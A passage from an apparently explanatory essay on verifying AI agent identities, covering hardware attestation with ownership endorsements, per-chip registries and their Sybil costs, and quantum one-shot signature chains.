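The most common response has been to check who manages the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines an attestation, which shows what code is running but not where, with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. In Sakurai's simpler scheme, an organisation signs the identifiers of the processors it manages, and anyone verifying an attestation checks that its identifier is on a signed certificate. This extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The check works even against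 someone with a stolen attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from.

Intel has a similar plan called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft, defines a format for them. The first version of Intel's tool only extracts the identifiers, according to a forum post by Intel moderator Benny_Intel.

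This brings back the trusted authority that attestation seemed to make unnecessary. According to the essay on blockchain networks, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could operate a machine or started to do so. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party host the machines and suggests cloud companies as natural candidates. Under such a rule, strangers would no longer trust the attestation of an agent that Alice ran at home.

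### Buying more chips

Even unbreakable hardware wouldn't limit Mallory to one identity, because she can buy another device. Suppose a registry allows one agent per chip, and a used phone with a suitable chip costs $50 and resells for $30. For the restaurant vote, Mallory needs ten extra phones. They cost her $200 after resale, though she could hijack laptops instead and pay nothing. If she buys the phones, she can win the $1,000 prize every month until she sells them.

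Keys held in hardware put a price on identities that would otherwise be free. Unlike Douceur's computational puzzles, they don't let a faster chip count as several chips. They cost honest people little if they already own a suitable device, but they favour anyone who has many devices, such as a phone dealer.

The registry also has to recognise a chip it has seen before. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) describes an identifier that links attestations to a particular Intel processor. If Mallory extracts one processor's attestation key and forges a thousand reports, they should all lead back to that processor, so the registry can still count them as one. But Intel's ownership endorsements use a different number, which changes after a factory reset, so a registry that counted by that number might let Mallory register one machine repeatedly.

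Counting processors works badly in the cloud, where many customers share a server. If Alice's and Bob's agents ran on the same processor, the registry would treat them as one, while Mallory could rent virtual machines on eleven servers for an hour and be counted as eleven. A permanent identifier also lets services track an agent wherever it is used. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the identifier, but the registry would still need something like a nullifier to detect when the same chip was used again.

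### Keys that can sign only once

Conventional hardware protects a key by making it hard to read. Quantum physics offers stronger protection because no process can copy an unknown quantum state. *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (Amos, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) defined signatures in which signing one message destroys the secret key. This is impossible with ordinary data because the owner could save a copy of the key before signing.

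In a one-shot scheme, the agent's quantum computer generates an ordinary public key *pk* and a secret key that is a quantum state. Signing a message measures the state. The result of the measurement is the signature, an ordinary string of bits, and the measurement destroys the key. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can produce a public key *pk* and two different messages *m* and *m*′ with signatures *s* and *s*′ such that

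Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) and Verify(*pk*, *m*′, *s*′)

both accept. The attacker is allowed to generate the keys. The guarantee therefore covers a dishonest owner, whereas the usual definition of a secure signature assumes that a referee keeps the secret key.

An agent that could sign only once wouldn't be much use, but it can use each signature to introduce its next key:

*s*₁ = Sign(*sk*₀; *m*₁, *pk*₁)

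*s*₂ = Sign(*sk*₁; *m*₂, *pk*₂)

If the registry certifies *pk*₀, anyone with the whole chain can verify the latest message. Two copies of the agent can't extend the chain in different directions, since that would require two signatures under one key. MAGIQ's XMSS keys don't prevent such a conflict, and Bob and Carol would have to compare signatures to discover it.

This scheme would prevent two machines from holding the same signing key at once. Mallory could still copy the agent's program and memory, but the copy couldn't sign. If she stole the key itself, Alice's agent would lose it and soon notice. The scheme wouldn't show who was using the key, because Mallory's programs could still send their messages to the one machine that held it. It also wouldn't limit the number of identities, because anyone can generate a new key pair from the public parameters, as *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot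 Signature Scheme* (2025) explains.

For several years it was unclear whether one-shot signatures were possible. The 2020 construction relied on an idealised black box that everyone could query but nobody could look inside, and its proof had a fatal error. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, gave the first construction whose proof needs no black box. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called learning with errors is hard, and that a program can be scrambled so that it doesn't reveal which of two equivalent programs it came from. The known methods for such scrambling are far too slow for everyday use.

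Later work has made the schemes more efficient. Shmueli and Zhandry's construction seems limited to signing one bit at a time, while *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* describes one that can sign whole messages. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) reduced the key size so that the number of qubits grows only in proportion to the security level, although its proof again uses a black box.

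*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) points out that only the signer needs a quantum computer, so Bob could verify the signatures on an ordinary phone. Alice's agent would need a quantum computer that could preserve the key between messages, perhaps for days. Alice couldn't back up the key, so if the quantum memory failed, alice-calendar couldn't sign and she would have to register a new key.
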